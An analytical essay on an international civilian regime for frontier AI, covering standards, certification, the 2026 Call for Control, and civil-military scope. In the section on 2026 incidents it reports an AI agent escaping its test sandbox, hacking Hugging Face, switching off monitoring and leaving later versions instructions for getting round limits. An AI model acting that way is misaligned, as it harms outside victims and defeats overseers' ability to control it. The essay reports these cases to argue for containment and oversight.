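# Designing an International Civilian Regime for Frontier AI: Standards, Monitoring, Incentives and Institutions

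## What a civilian regime is and where the idea stands

An international civilian regime for frontier AI is an arrangement in which states would hold the companies that build the most capable AI models to common safety rules, as they already hold airlines and shipping lines to common rules. No such regime exists yet. Researchers had sketched designs for one by 2023, and in September 2026 leaders from 20 countries asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could be central to it.

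Much of the vocabulary comes from *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by Trager, Harack and colleagues, whose twelve authors came mostly from universities and policy institutes, with two from Microsoft. The paper defines civilian AI as all AI except what a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as the military or intelligence services. Under this definition, a model's status depends on who built it, so a commercial model stays civilian even when an army rents it. But the paper also says the distinction depends on the context in which the technology is used, which would seem to make the rented model non-civilian. The builder test is probably more workable, since a regulator can find out who trained a model far more easily than what every customer does with it. The paper proposes starting with civilian AI partly because private firms build most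 of the leading models.

Frontier AI means general-purpose models capable enough to pose serious risks to public safety. A narrow program that designs toxic molecules may be very dangerous, but it falls outside this definition because it is not general-purpose. A regime is the set of rules, checks, incentives and institutions that together govern an activity across borders, so it includes more than a treaty or an agency. Trager and colleagues point out that in aviation, the international body sets minimum standards and audits states, while much of the direct effect on safety comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports.

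### Why national rules leave gaps

A developer's home state, meaning the state with legal authority over the developer or its data centre, can on its own license firms, require tests before release and make companies liable for damage. Problems arise when developers or data centres are outside that authority.

People in almost any country can use a model over the internet, so a model that one state regulates badly can harm people in another. Trager and colleagues give the examples of fraudulent emails aimed at targets abroad and a biological agent designed with AI in one country and released in another. The harmed country has no say in how the developer tested the model.

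Copying makes this worse, because a trained model is a digital file that a thief can duplicate exactly and carry away on ordinary consumer storage. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so many more groups could use a stolen model than could have built it. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight model, because anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The spread of dangerous capabilities, model files or know-how to more actors is usually called proliferation. Once it has happened, the home state's rules apply only to the copies within its borders.

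Governments also compete. A state that wants its own firms to win may relax its rules, and its rivals may do the same. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies similarly told the US government in a 2026 statement that no single company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the US to support an international effort to build the tools that would let states control the pace, but did not ask for a pause.

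This last argument is the weakest, because competition sometimes makes rules stricter. After the European Union adopted its data protection law in 2016, large technology companies changed their privacy policies to keep their European customers, and Trager and colleagues cite effects on company policy and government regulation in at least 120 countries. Firms under strict rules also have a reason to lobby for the same rules abroad, as American industry is thought to have done for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals. But a large market has this effect only on developers who want to sell there, so it does little about models kept for internal use or developers content with customers elsewhere.

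A civilian regime would set common minimum standards where states' interests overlap most, which Trager and colleagues take to be public safety. It would not require identical laws everywhere, so states could continue to disagree about issues such as privacy.

### Four areas of design, and one proposal

Trager and colleagues sort the choices that such a regime faces into four overlapping areas: standards, monitoring, incentives, and the governance of the institutions themselves. One question about standards is who decides which tests a model must pass before release, when most of the people able to write such tests work for the companies that would have to take them. Monitoring is the regular gathering of information on whether states and firms keep the rules, and one choice is whether international auditors examine a country's regulator or go into the developer's own offices. Incentives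 include what a state loses if it lets a favoured company skip the tests. Governance includes who sits on the board that would have to find the United States or China in breach.

The answers constrain one another. A government that fears losing its companies' secrets to foreign inspectors will push for audits of regulators only, and a government without a voice on the board has little reason to accept the board's penalties. Disputes about monitoring are often about verification, which is narrower than monitoring and means checking a specific claim by a state or firm against evidence the claimant does not control.

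The paper proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave firms to national regulators. A group of willing states would set it up and agree on minimum standards. The IAIO would then check whether each state has written the standards into its law and whether its regulator can reliably enforce them. This is called jurisdictional certification. Members would back it with conditional market access, refusing to import goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states and, if they choose, refusing to export inputs such as specialised chips to those states. An optional rule would make these restrictions a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading freely with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest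 that a few major players could be enough to begin with, since their trade policies would give others a reason to join. Whether a few would be enough depends heavily on which players they are.

The proposal borrows from organisations that already do something similar in other industries, and Trager and colleagues contrast it with the nuclear one. Four of them serve as comparisons throughout:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its own aviation industry and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards.
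- The International Maritime Organization (IMO), also a UN agency, audits states against its shipping standards but has no enforcement powers of its own. Ports supply the force, because they can detain or turn away ships from a state that has fallen out of compliance.
- The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) evaluates whether states have adequate rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, and whether the authorities carry them out effectively. It places states with weak measures on a "black" or a "grey" list.
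- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear safeguards, the commitments that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, and can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. Its board guarantees seats to the ten states that the previous board judges most advanced in atomic technology.

Under the IAIO plan, a national regulator deals with the company and can act quickly when it finds a violation. A referral to the Security Council, by contrast, takes time and, as Trager and colleagues note, involves world powers whose interests diverge.

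### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The IAIO was still a proposal in December 2026, but more governments had become willing to talk publicly about some kind of institution. On 21 September, at UN headquarters in New York, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page appeal. It followed a summer of incidents, which The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts. OpenAI said in July that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their models had also broken into other organisations during tests.

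Reports differ on how many countries the signatories represent. The original text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A press release in Finnish, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also gives 22 leaders and 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave 21 countries, perhaps by counting one for each national signatory, though a late addition could also explain the difference. The launch list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, and it stayed open to others.

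The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also want UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and look into founding an international body that would set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together once AI systems pass certain capability levels.

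Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. This is a serious gap, because in 2023 Trager and colleagues named the first three as states at the forefront of AI. Most signatories are therefore not home to the companies they want to control. Those companies do have customers in the signatory states, above all in the European Union, so any pressure would have to come largely through access to those markets, though the appeal does not mention trade.

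The statement leaves much else open. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that it binds nobody, founds no agency, sets no capability thresholds and creates no global testing regime. Of the four areas of design, it mainly covers standards and monitoring, and even there "enable verification" could mean inspecting companies, auditing states or helping states check on one another. It includes no penalty for ignoring the rules and no reward for keeping them, apart from the general promise of wider access to expertise. It also gives no detail on who would run the institution, beyond the reference to UN members. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, since only a government can make a test mandatory for an unwilling firm. The signatories also did not distinguish between civilian and military AI.

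Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). If he meant the comparison strictly, it suggests a body with international inspectors rather than one like the IAIO. He may only have meant that the world needs a body of comparable importance, and the text he signed doesn't commit him to either reading.

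Some critics thought the exercise was a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that politicians were losing control of companies, not of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement takes years to negotiate, while the European Union and the US government could act at once by enforcing European legislation and laws against computer intrusion, and by holding developers liable. The record so far supports him on timing. Trager and colleagues recommended in 2023 that states use a global summit to launch the work and agree on the regime's structure within six months of the summit, but three years later there is no such structure. However, his remedy depends on the will of a US government that did not sign even a non-binding appeal, and a conviction in an American court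 would not stop a copied model from running elsewhere. His argument is therefore stronger as a case for enforcing national law in the meantime than as a case against starting negotiations.

WAM (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal on the day of its launch, along with a first brief on loss of human control from the UN's new scientific panel on AI. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron held a video meeting with about 50 participants, which produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Only six states signed, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had already backed the September appeal. The prime ministers of Britain and Japan and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part without signing.

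The Paris text does go further in one respect, because seven companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the commitments are that developers will disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results will go into a public directory. The French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. The complaint seems fair when it comes to what happens to a company that breaks its commitments.

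Britain has said it will put AI near the top of the agenda when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Three days after the Paris meeting, it also signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), in which the two governments promise closer dialogue on "complementary and interoperable" international governance of AI. The statement is not legally binding and does not mention the September appeal.

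## How the technology's features shape the design

When Støre compared the institution he wanted to the IAEA, he was also comparing AI to nuclear technology. The difference between the two affects the design, because inspectors can weigh uranium but not software. Trager and colleagues name four features of a technology that a regime has to fit: how far it is dual-use, how a violation would affect society, whether anyone can control the inputs, and how likely a violation is to be discovered. They also stress that most AI expertise sits in a few private firms, and that a trained model is cheap to run and easy to copy. They were writing in 2023, and the events of 2026 provide better evidence on several of these points.

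### Dual use

"Dual-use" can mean that a technology has both civilian and military uses, which mainly affects where a civilian regime's scope should end. It can also mean that the same capability helps some civilians and harms others, which is harder for civilian rules to handle. A security firm may use a model to find weaknesses in a customer's software, and a criminal may use it for the same task. Trager and colleagues point out that no technical test reliably separates misuse from legitimate use.

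The code of a software security fix can help both users and attackers. A browser maker may publish the code before its users receive the update, and until they do, attackers can use it to exploit the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, an open-weight model called GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

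Banning a capability entirely would take it away from defenders too, and banning only harmful purposes is hard to enforce because the developer usually can't see what the purpose is. Chemical weapons law relies partly on purpose, forbidding states to produce the weapons but making limited exceptions for uses such as medicine and research. But that treaty also has inspectors who can visit any member state to look for banned chemicals (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). For AI, dual use favours rules about what a model can do and who may use its most dangerous functions. For example, a developer could offer advanced hacking functions only to security firms whose identity it has checked. Export control groups already allow some buyers but not others to have certain ordinary chemicals and laboratory equipment. Restricting AI functions in this way works only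 while the developer controls access to the model.

### What one violation can do

Penalties after the event can work well when each violation does limited harm. In 2015 a charter flight crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh, and the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from that airport. This came too late for the people on board but reduced the risk to later passengers. Even aviation doesn't rely on penalties alone. China recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards.

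If one violation could harm people on a much larger scale, a later penalty would be of little use, and the company might not be able to pay for the damage. The regime then has to check before the dangerous step. Trager and colleagues argue for rules that apply before and throughout training, while few actors have the computing power to take part and there is no finished model to contain. They also warn that frontier models' capabilities may be unpredictable. Before training, an inspector has no model to test and can only check such things as the security of the data centre and the developer's plan for stopping the run. Tests of the model itself have to follow during training and before release.

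The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that even this is incomplete. LB.ua's *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that an OpenAI agent (a program that acts over many steps without a person directing each one) tried to leave its isolated test environment on 9 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. The agent ran on several advanced models, including one that OpenAI had not yet announced. According to Patria.cz's *Autonomní agent AI se při bezpečnostním testu vymkl kontrole, uvedla OpenAI*, OpenAI said the agent broke in while trying to achieve the goal of its test. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed affected three organisations.

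In these cases the harm reached outsiders during testing. A rule that only required tests before release would not have prevented it, and might have led to more of the testing that caused it. A regime that requires testing therefore also needs a standard for containing the tests.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about how bad a violation could get. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of agent incidents, not all of them at OpenAI. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The case for checks before training rests mainly on what more capable models might do, so it will be less persuasive to people who doubt that such models are coming or that they would be dangerous.

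### How violations come to light

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. Its staff found traces of the agent in system logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, according to LB.ua, by which time Hugging Face had announced the breach and contacted the FBI. The two companies first spoke around 20 July, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July, twelve days after the agent first tried to get out. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clement Delangue, said his company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the attacker was so capable. A victim with less expertise might have taken much longer to notice the breach.

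This timeline shows a weakness in the usual remedy of requiring developers to report serious incidents. After the attack, US Congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure. But if the reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, OpenAI would have had nothing to report for the first week. A reporting rule would need to be paired with a duty to monitor agents closely enough to notice an escape, and with a contact point where victims can raise the alarm. According to Patria.cz, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that laboratories and government evaluators must be able to contain such incidents, monitor them and inform the people affected, and that none of this exists today.

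Older regimes have also depended on outsiders to reveal violations. Wasil and colleagues recount how an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, after which IAEA inspectors investigated and found violations. Defectors revealed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, which broke a treaty that had no formal process for inspections. Inspection worked better at some nuclear arms control sites. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors around the clock at certain facilities of the other, where they checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. Similar checks at the gate of a data centre would be much less useful, because a person can carry a model out on a small storage device.

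Insiders matter more when outsiders are unlikely to discover a problem. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed executives with concerns about how OpenAI monitored its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that the company added no security measures. A protected way to contact a regulator would have given those employees another place to raise their concerns. The regulator would also need to set a threshold for how serious a report must be, since it could not investigate tens of thousands of them.

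### Were these just engineering failures?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the incidents provide little evidence about the dangers of AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do. He blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to hold the agents, which he called "leaky and horribly designed." He considers such incidents "totally preventable." Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has likewise said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

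LeCun has some support from people who don't share his general optimism. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Marcus (2026) quotes in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to a popular description of the agents as secret civilisations, but still thought the incident showed a need for far better evaluation and sandboxing. Emails that the New York Times saw also suggest poor management. However, sources told Reuters that the system had previously left instructions for later versions on getting round internal limits, and had switched off monitoring. This fits LeCun's account less well because it is hard to see who would have asked for it, though the sources are unnamed.

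Even if LeCun is right about the cause, states can't necessarily leave the problem to the companies, because much of what safety regulators handle is preventable failure. An airline that skips maintenance also has an engineering problem, and its passengers still want a regulator. OpenAI had more money and talent than almost any other developer, and its executives had reportedly been warned, yet the failure still harmed outsiders. This is a good case for a binding containment standard and for holding companies liable when they fail to meet it. It is a much weaker case for limiting the size of the models anyone may train, since a better sandbox might have been enough to prevent the failure.

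### Expertise inside a few firms

De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction. Regulatory capture means that dominant firms influence the rules to protect their position and keep smaller rivals out. This is a real risk when developers have so much of the expertise. A regulator that can't design a test for dangerous capabilities has to ask the companies for help, and they may suggest tests that they already pass or that only they can afford.

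A new body will have to use this expertise, so it needs a structured way to do it. ICAO, for example, draws on industry specialists through its Air Navigation Commission and technical panels. The same feature is also a reason to invest public money in evaluators who don't work for a developer, so that officials have someone else to ask. High thresholds can also protect small firms. Trager and colleagues note that a carefully designed cap on training compute would affect only the leading companies, because frontier models cost so much to train.

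The 2026 incidents complicate the 2023 picture. LeCun says that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, and Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher raised the same problem. If they are right, the firms that know most about building models may not be the most expert in containing them. Many security specialists work elsewhere, so a regime could write good containment rules with less help from developers than it would need for, say, tests of an unreleased model's biological knowledge.

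### Inputs that can be counted

Developers need algorithms, data and computing power to build a frontier model. Algorithms spread through papers and job changes, and anyone with access to a dataset can copy it. Computing power comes from specialised chips, which are rivalrous, meaning that one party's possession of a chip excludes another's. Inspectors can also count the chips in a building. The supply chain for these chips is highly concentrated, so a few states could track or restrict most of them.

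This favours controls on hardware, such as licences for large data centres and limits on exports. Trager and colleagues recommend that states explore a register of who owns specialised AI chips, with a unique identifier for each piece of hardware. But even a complete register would only show who could train a large model. The same chips can also be used to answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations, so officials would need other evidence of what a data centre is doing.

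Better algorithms weaken the method further. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, just over a quarter as many. Yet it scores 148 on Epoch's combined index of capabilities, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

### Cheap copies and the open-weight lag

Hardware controls lose most of their effect once a model is trained, because running it takes far less computing power than training it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match the performance of frontier models within a year. Trager and colleagues judge that determined states, and perhaps others, can steal models. A regime therefore needs to require minimum security for model files and decide on any open release beforehand, because copies cannot be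 recalled afterwards.

How soon people can download a frontier capability depends on how far open-weight models trail the leaders. Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it estimated a lag of four months, or 8 points on its index, for the period since January. The increase is too small to show much about the trend. The lag also varies by skill. In October 2026 Epoch found that GLM-5.3, then the top open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months.

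These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests, and its data suggest that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. The analysis acknowledges that the data are imperfect. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and if those companies run the models badly, the gap looks larger than it is.

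Either way, the lag is months rather than many years. If a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January, an open-weight model may have it before the end of the year. A regime that covers only closed models would allow time to repair vulnerable software and prepare other defences, which may be very valuable, but it would not keep the skill scarce. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, went further after the Hugging Face attack. He said, according to Patria.cz, that his firm's own agents had already produced similar results without needing the newest models.

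A longer-lasting limit would have to include the open-weight developers. Many of the strongest are now Chinese, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. This has changed since Trager and colleagues wrote. In the count they used for 2022, China had only 3 significant machine learning systems, compared with 16 for the United States and 8 for the United Kingdom. How fast these developers would advance if the leaders slowed down is less clear. Some may rely on distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in which case rules for the leaders would slow the followers too.

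### Five technologies compared

The institutions that govern aviation, shipping, nuclear power and finance developed around technologies with different features. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Feature | Aviation | Shipping | Nuclear power | Finance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Moderate; a passenger flight is easy to recognise | Moderate; cargo can hide weapons | High; some plants can make reactor fuel or bomb material | High; a criminal payment can look ordinary | High; the same skill finds flaws for defenders and attackers |
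| Harm from one violation | Usually one aircraft | Usually one ship or coastline | Possibly a whole region | Usually small, occasionally severe | Modest so far; possibly very large |
| Control of inputs | Good; few firms build large aircraft | Good; ships are large and registered | Good; the material is scarce and measurable | Weak, though banks act as gatekeepers | Good for chips, poor for data and algorithms |
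| Chance of discovery | High; crashes are public | Fairly high; ports can inspect ships | High at declared sites, low at secret ones | Low for one payment, better for patterns | Low unless developers monitor well or victims notice |
| Expertise | Industry and experienced regulators | Industry and experienced regulators | State agencies and industry | Banks and supervisors | Mostly a few private firms |
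| Ease of copying | Low | Low | Low for material, higher for know-how | High for methods | Very high once a model exists |

Before training, when its main input is physical, frontier AI most resembles nuclear power. Once trained, it moves as data and is more like finance. A regime might reasonably borrow from both, though neither comparison holds completely.

With nuclear power, the danger begins when someone steals the finished product. An inspector can find that uranium is missing, but copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The IAEA also concentrates on states that might secretly divert material to weapons. Inspectors looking for deliberate cheating could easily miss an accident like the one in July 2026, when a company lost control of its own test.

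Financial regulators have long dealt with violations that are hard to see. They require banks to check their customers, and a company that sells access to a model could do the same. But stopping most money laundering achieves a good deal even if some criminals get through. If a single copy of a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, stopping most copies might achieve very little.

Countries can enforce shipping rules at their ports because every vessel eventually has to dock. An AI service reaches its users over the internet without any such stop. A government could block the service or payments to it, but someone who has already downloaded a model can run it offline.

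Aviation comes closest to what Trager and colleagues propose, but it has a long history of investigated accidents to learn from, and a crash is obvious. AI developers have no comparable history yet, and OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agent had attacked another company.

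## Where civilian rules end and military AI begins

Aviation law, shipping law and nuclear safeguards all exempt some military activity, and a civilian regime for AI would do so by definition, which leaves a large gap. Trager and colleagues accept that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, and that rival militaries may take greater risks than competing companies. They recall that Manhattan Project scientists believed there was a small risk that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that the test went ahead anyway. They want states to address military AI at the same time as civilian AI, but they give civilian AI priority.

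### The case for starting with civilian AI

The paper's first reason is that private firms lead the field. Nuclear weapons and the internet began in state programmes, but in 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Harack (2024) writes in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* that civilian AI "appears to be in the lead."

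Private companies still appear to be the ones building frontier models. Companies were running the tests that went wrong in summer 2026, and companies also train the strongest Chinese open-weight models. But private companies can have military customers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If anything, such contracts strengthen the case for civilian rules, because a safety standard for commercial models would also cover much of the AI that militaries use under contract.

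They also give the state more influence over the companies. Early in 2026 the department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. The company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department labelled it a supply-chain risk. This falls far short of taking over a laboratory, but it suggests that private leadership depends partly on what governments will tolerate. Trager and colleagues qualified their claim with "at least for now".

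The second reason was that civilian regulation seemed feasible. In 2023 every leading AI state was discussing domestic rules, and the paper called an international component the natural next step. States have been slow to take that step, and the September appeal and the Paris Call are only declarations. A text limited to civilian AI might have attracted more support than the appeal did, so the appeal is an imperfect test of the argument. Still, there is little evidence so far that states can agree on civilian rules quickly.

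The third reason is that arms control is slow and often fails, as the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia suggest. Wasil and colleagues describe how START II never entered into force, and how Russia halted inspections under its successor, New START, in August 2022. Six months later Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing a separate dispute over Western support for Ukraine.

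However, some arms control has done better. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and binds armies directly, although Syria used chemical weapons while a member. Some obstacles to arms control also apply to civilian agreements. The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information, and AI companies will raise the same objection to civilian inspectors. Military agreements are hard, but the difference in difficulty between them and civilian ones is probably smaller than the third argument implies. The best reason to begin with civilian AI is still that commercial companies are building the models.

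### Where other regimes draw the line

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the treaty that created ICAO, applies only to civil aircraft. Under Article 3, aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" count as state aircraft. According to ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994), an aircraft's status depends on its use. Its owner, registration and markings are only evidence of that use, so the same aircraft can be civil on one flight and a state aircraft on the next.

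Under the exemption, a state aircraft needs permission to fly over or land in another country, and a government that writes rules for its own military aircraft must still have "due regard" for the safety of civil ones. The treaty also does not specify whether a flight carrying a head of state or fighting a fire counts as civil, or exactly when an aircraft is "used in" military service. Airline pilots repeatedly asked ICAO to settle the matter. In 1989 its members voted 25 to 21 against giving the question to their legal committee as a top priority. When the secretariat wrote its study, no ICAO body had ever interpreted the clause.

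Maritime safety rules mostly exempt warships. The navigation chapter of SOLAS, the IMO's main safety treaty, also exempts naval auxiliaries and other ships that a government owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial service. A state-owned shipping line that carries paying freight still has to follow the rules. The treaty encourages exempt ships to act consistently with the chapter where reasonable and practicable, but a port cannot detain a foreign warship for failing to do so.

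Nuclear safeguards have a more elaborate exemption. States without nuclear weapons promised to accept IAEA checks on all their peaceful nuclear material, as the preamble to the agreement that the UK government (2018) made with the agency recalls. But a state may withdraw material from those checks for a military use that its treaties do not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine. Paragraph 14 of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets out the procedure:

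- The state tells the agency about the activity and makes clear that it breaks no earlier promise to use the material peacefully.
- It also makes clear that the material will not go into nuclear weapons while the checks are suspended.
- The two sides agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which the checks will not apply.
- The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unchecked material.
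- The checks apply again as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency has to agree to the arrangement, but agreeing does not involve approving the military activity or learning anything classified about it. In more than fifty years, nobody has completed an arrangement under the clause. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report* lists Australia, Brazil and South Korea as the countries now in talks. A South Korean official told the paper that the main difficulty was letting the agency verify the fuel without exposing military secrets.

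States also dispute who should decide. On 18 November China's ambassador to the agency said that its board and all its members should settle the checks on South Korea's submarine fuel. The United States replied that the agency already has authority to negotiate them (VOA, *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*). Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation*, argues that all three programmes will exploit critical weaknesses in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards. Australia, Britain and the United States disagree. In June they told the IAEA board that the agency would be able to confirm that Australia had diverted no declared material and had no undeclared material (*Agenda item 11*, Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), but nobody can judge that properly until the arrangement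 exists.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general exemption for the military. It counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. One permitted purpose is protection against chemical attack, so an army may keep a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, but a private company may not stockpile it for use as a weapon. Inspectors can measure the quantity, and several tonnes would be hard to explain as a supply for testing masks.

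### One commercial model, three possible lines

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to the public. A defence ministry rents access, later obtains its own copy, and trains that copy further on classified data to plan cyberattacks. Lawyers could separate civilian from military AI by who controls the project, what the model is for, or the model's own features, all of which have been tried in aviation.

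Under a control test, the original model is civilian because a company built it for commercial sale, and it stays civilian while the ministry rents it. The adapted copy falls outside the rules because state employees made it for a military purpose. A regulator can usually apply this test by looking at contracts and at who manages the work. The test is harder to apply if the company's own engineers adapt the model on the ministry's instructions, because it may be unclear whether they are working under the state's "direct authority", the phrase in Trager and colleagues' definition. The Paris Convention of 1919 used a simple rule for aeroplanes, counting any aircraft as military if a person in military service commanded it on assignment. A similar rule for AI would be easy to abuse, because a government could exempt a project by putting an officer in charge.

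A test of intended use works more like the Chicago Convention. The rented model is civilian when it handles the ministry's payroll and military when it helps choose targets, so a state cannot exempt ordinary office software merely by owning it. The European Union's AI Act already has a version of this test. It excludes AI systems sold or used, with or without modification, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, the company's public product remains subject to the law even though a ministry also uses it.

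But use is hard to observe. A pilot files a flight plan, whereas nobody outside a ministry sees what its staff ask a model on a classified network. A general-purpose model also has no settled use during training, when the regime already needs to apply. Inspectors can compare a chemical stockpile with its stated purpose, but they can learn little from a model's size about whether its owner wants it for medical research or for war.

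Defining military AI by a model's features would avoid questions about motive, but it would probably fail because so many of a model's skills are dual-use. A similar attempt failed for aircraft. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned German military aviation, and the victors wanted a technical way to tell military aircraft from civil ones. Their expert commission said this was impossible, but the victors insisted. After months of debate, the commission produced the "Nine Rules" of 1922, based on features such as engine size, speed and useful load. Many civil aircraft soon proved to have the same features as military ones, and the rules were later abandoned.

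A regime could still use a model's features to decide its scope, by covering every model above some level of capability, whoever holds it. The ministry's adapted copy would then remain covered. This is the most complete rule, but the regime would no longer be civilian, because the armed forces would have to accept it too.

In this example, the control test seems the best starting point, if the exemption covers only what the ministry adds. The company would still have to test and secure the original model before handing over a copy, and the rules would still cover the company's own copies. If the ministry later released its version for commercial use, that version would need new tests, much as safeguards apply again when nuclear material goes back to a reactor for peaceful use.

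### Taking a project under state authority

The control test lets a state escape the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry. Trager and colleagues' definition also requires a "sensitive purpose", so nationalising a consumer chatbot would not formally exempt it. In practice, however, the state would judge its own purposes and could classify the evidence.

Moving an AI project under military control to escape civilian rules would be expensive at present, because developers depend on commercial customers and a secret military project cannot easily sell to the public. Military exemptions in other fields can also bring restrictions. State aircraft, for example, need permission to fly abroad, but a model that never leaves a military data centre needs no one's permission. The temptation also grows as the technology advances, because a government is most likely to take over a project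 when it expects a decisive military advantage from it. That may also be when the model is most dangerous. A strict civilian regime could even encourage takeovers by making the military label more valuable.

Civilian rules may still influence armies indirectly. Trager and colleagues point out that civilian technology and supply chains underlie most military technology, and they expect civilian safety standards to become a de facto standard for military AI. This is plausible for security and reliability, because armies also want models that cannot be stolen and that do what their operators intend. It is much less plausible for limits on use, because a ministry that wants to plan cyberattacks will ask for a version without the refusals that civilian rules require. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about limits of this kind. Civilian standards also have less influence if a state trains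 its own model from the start.

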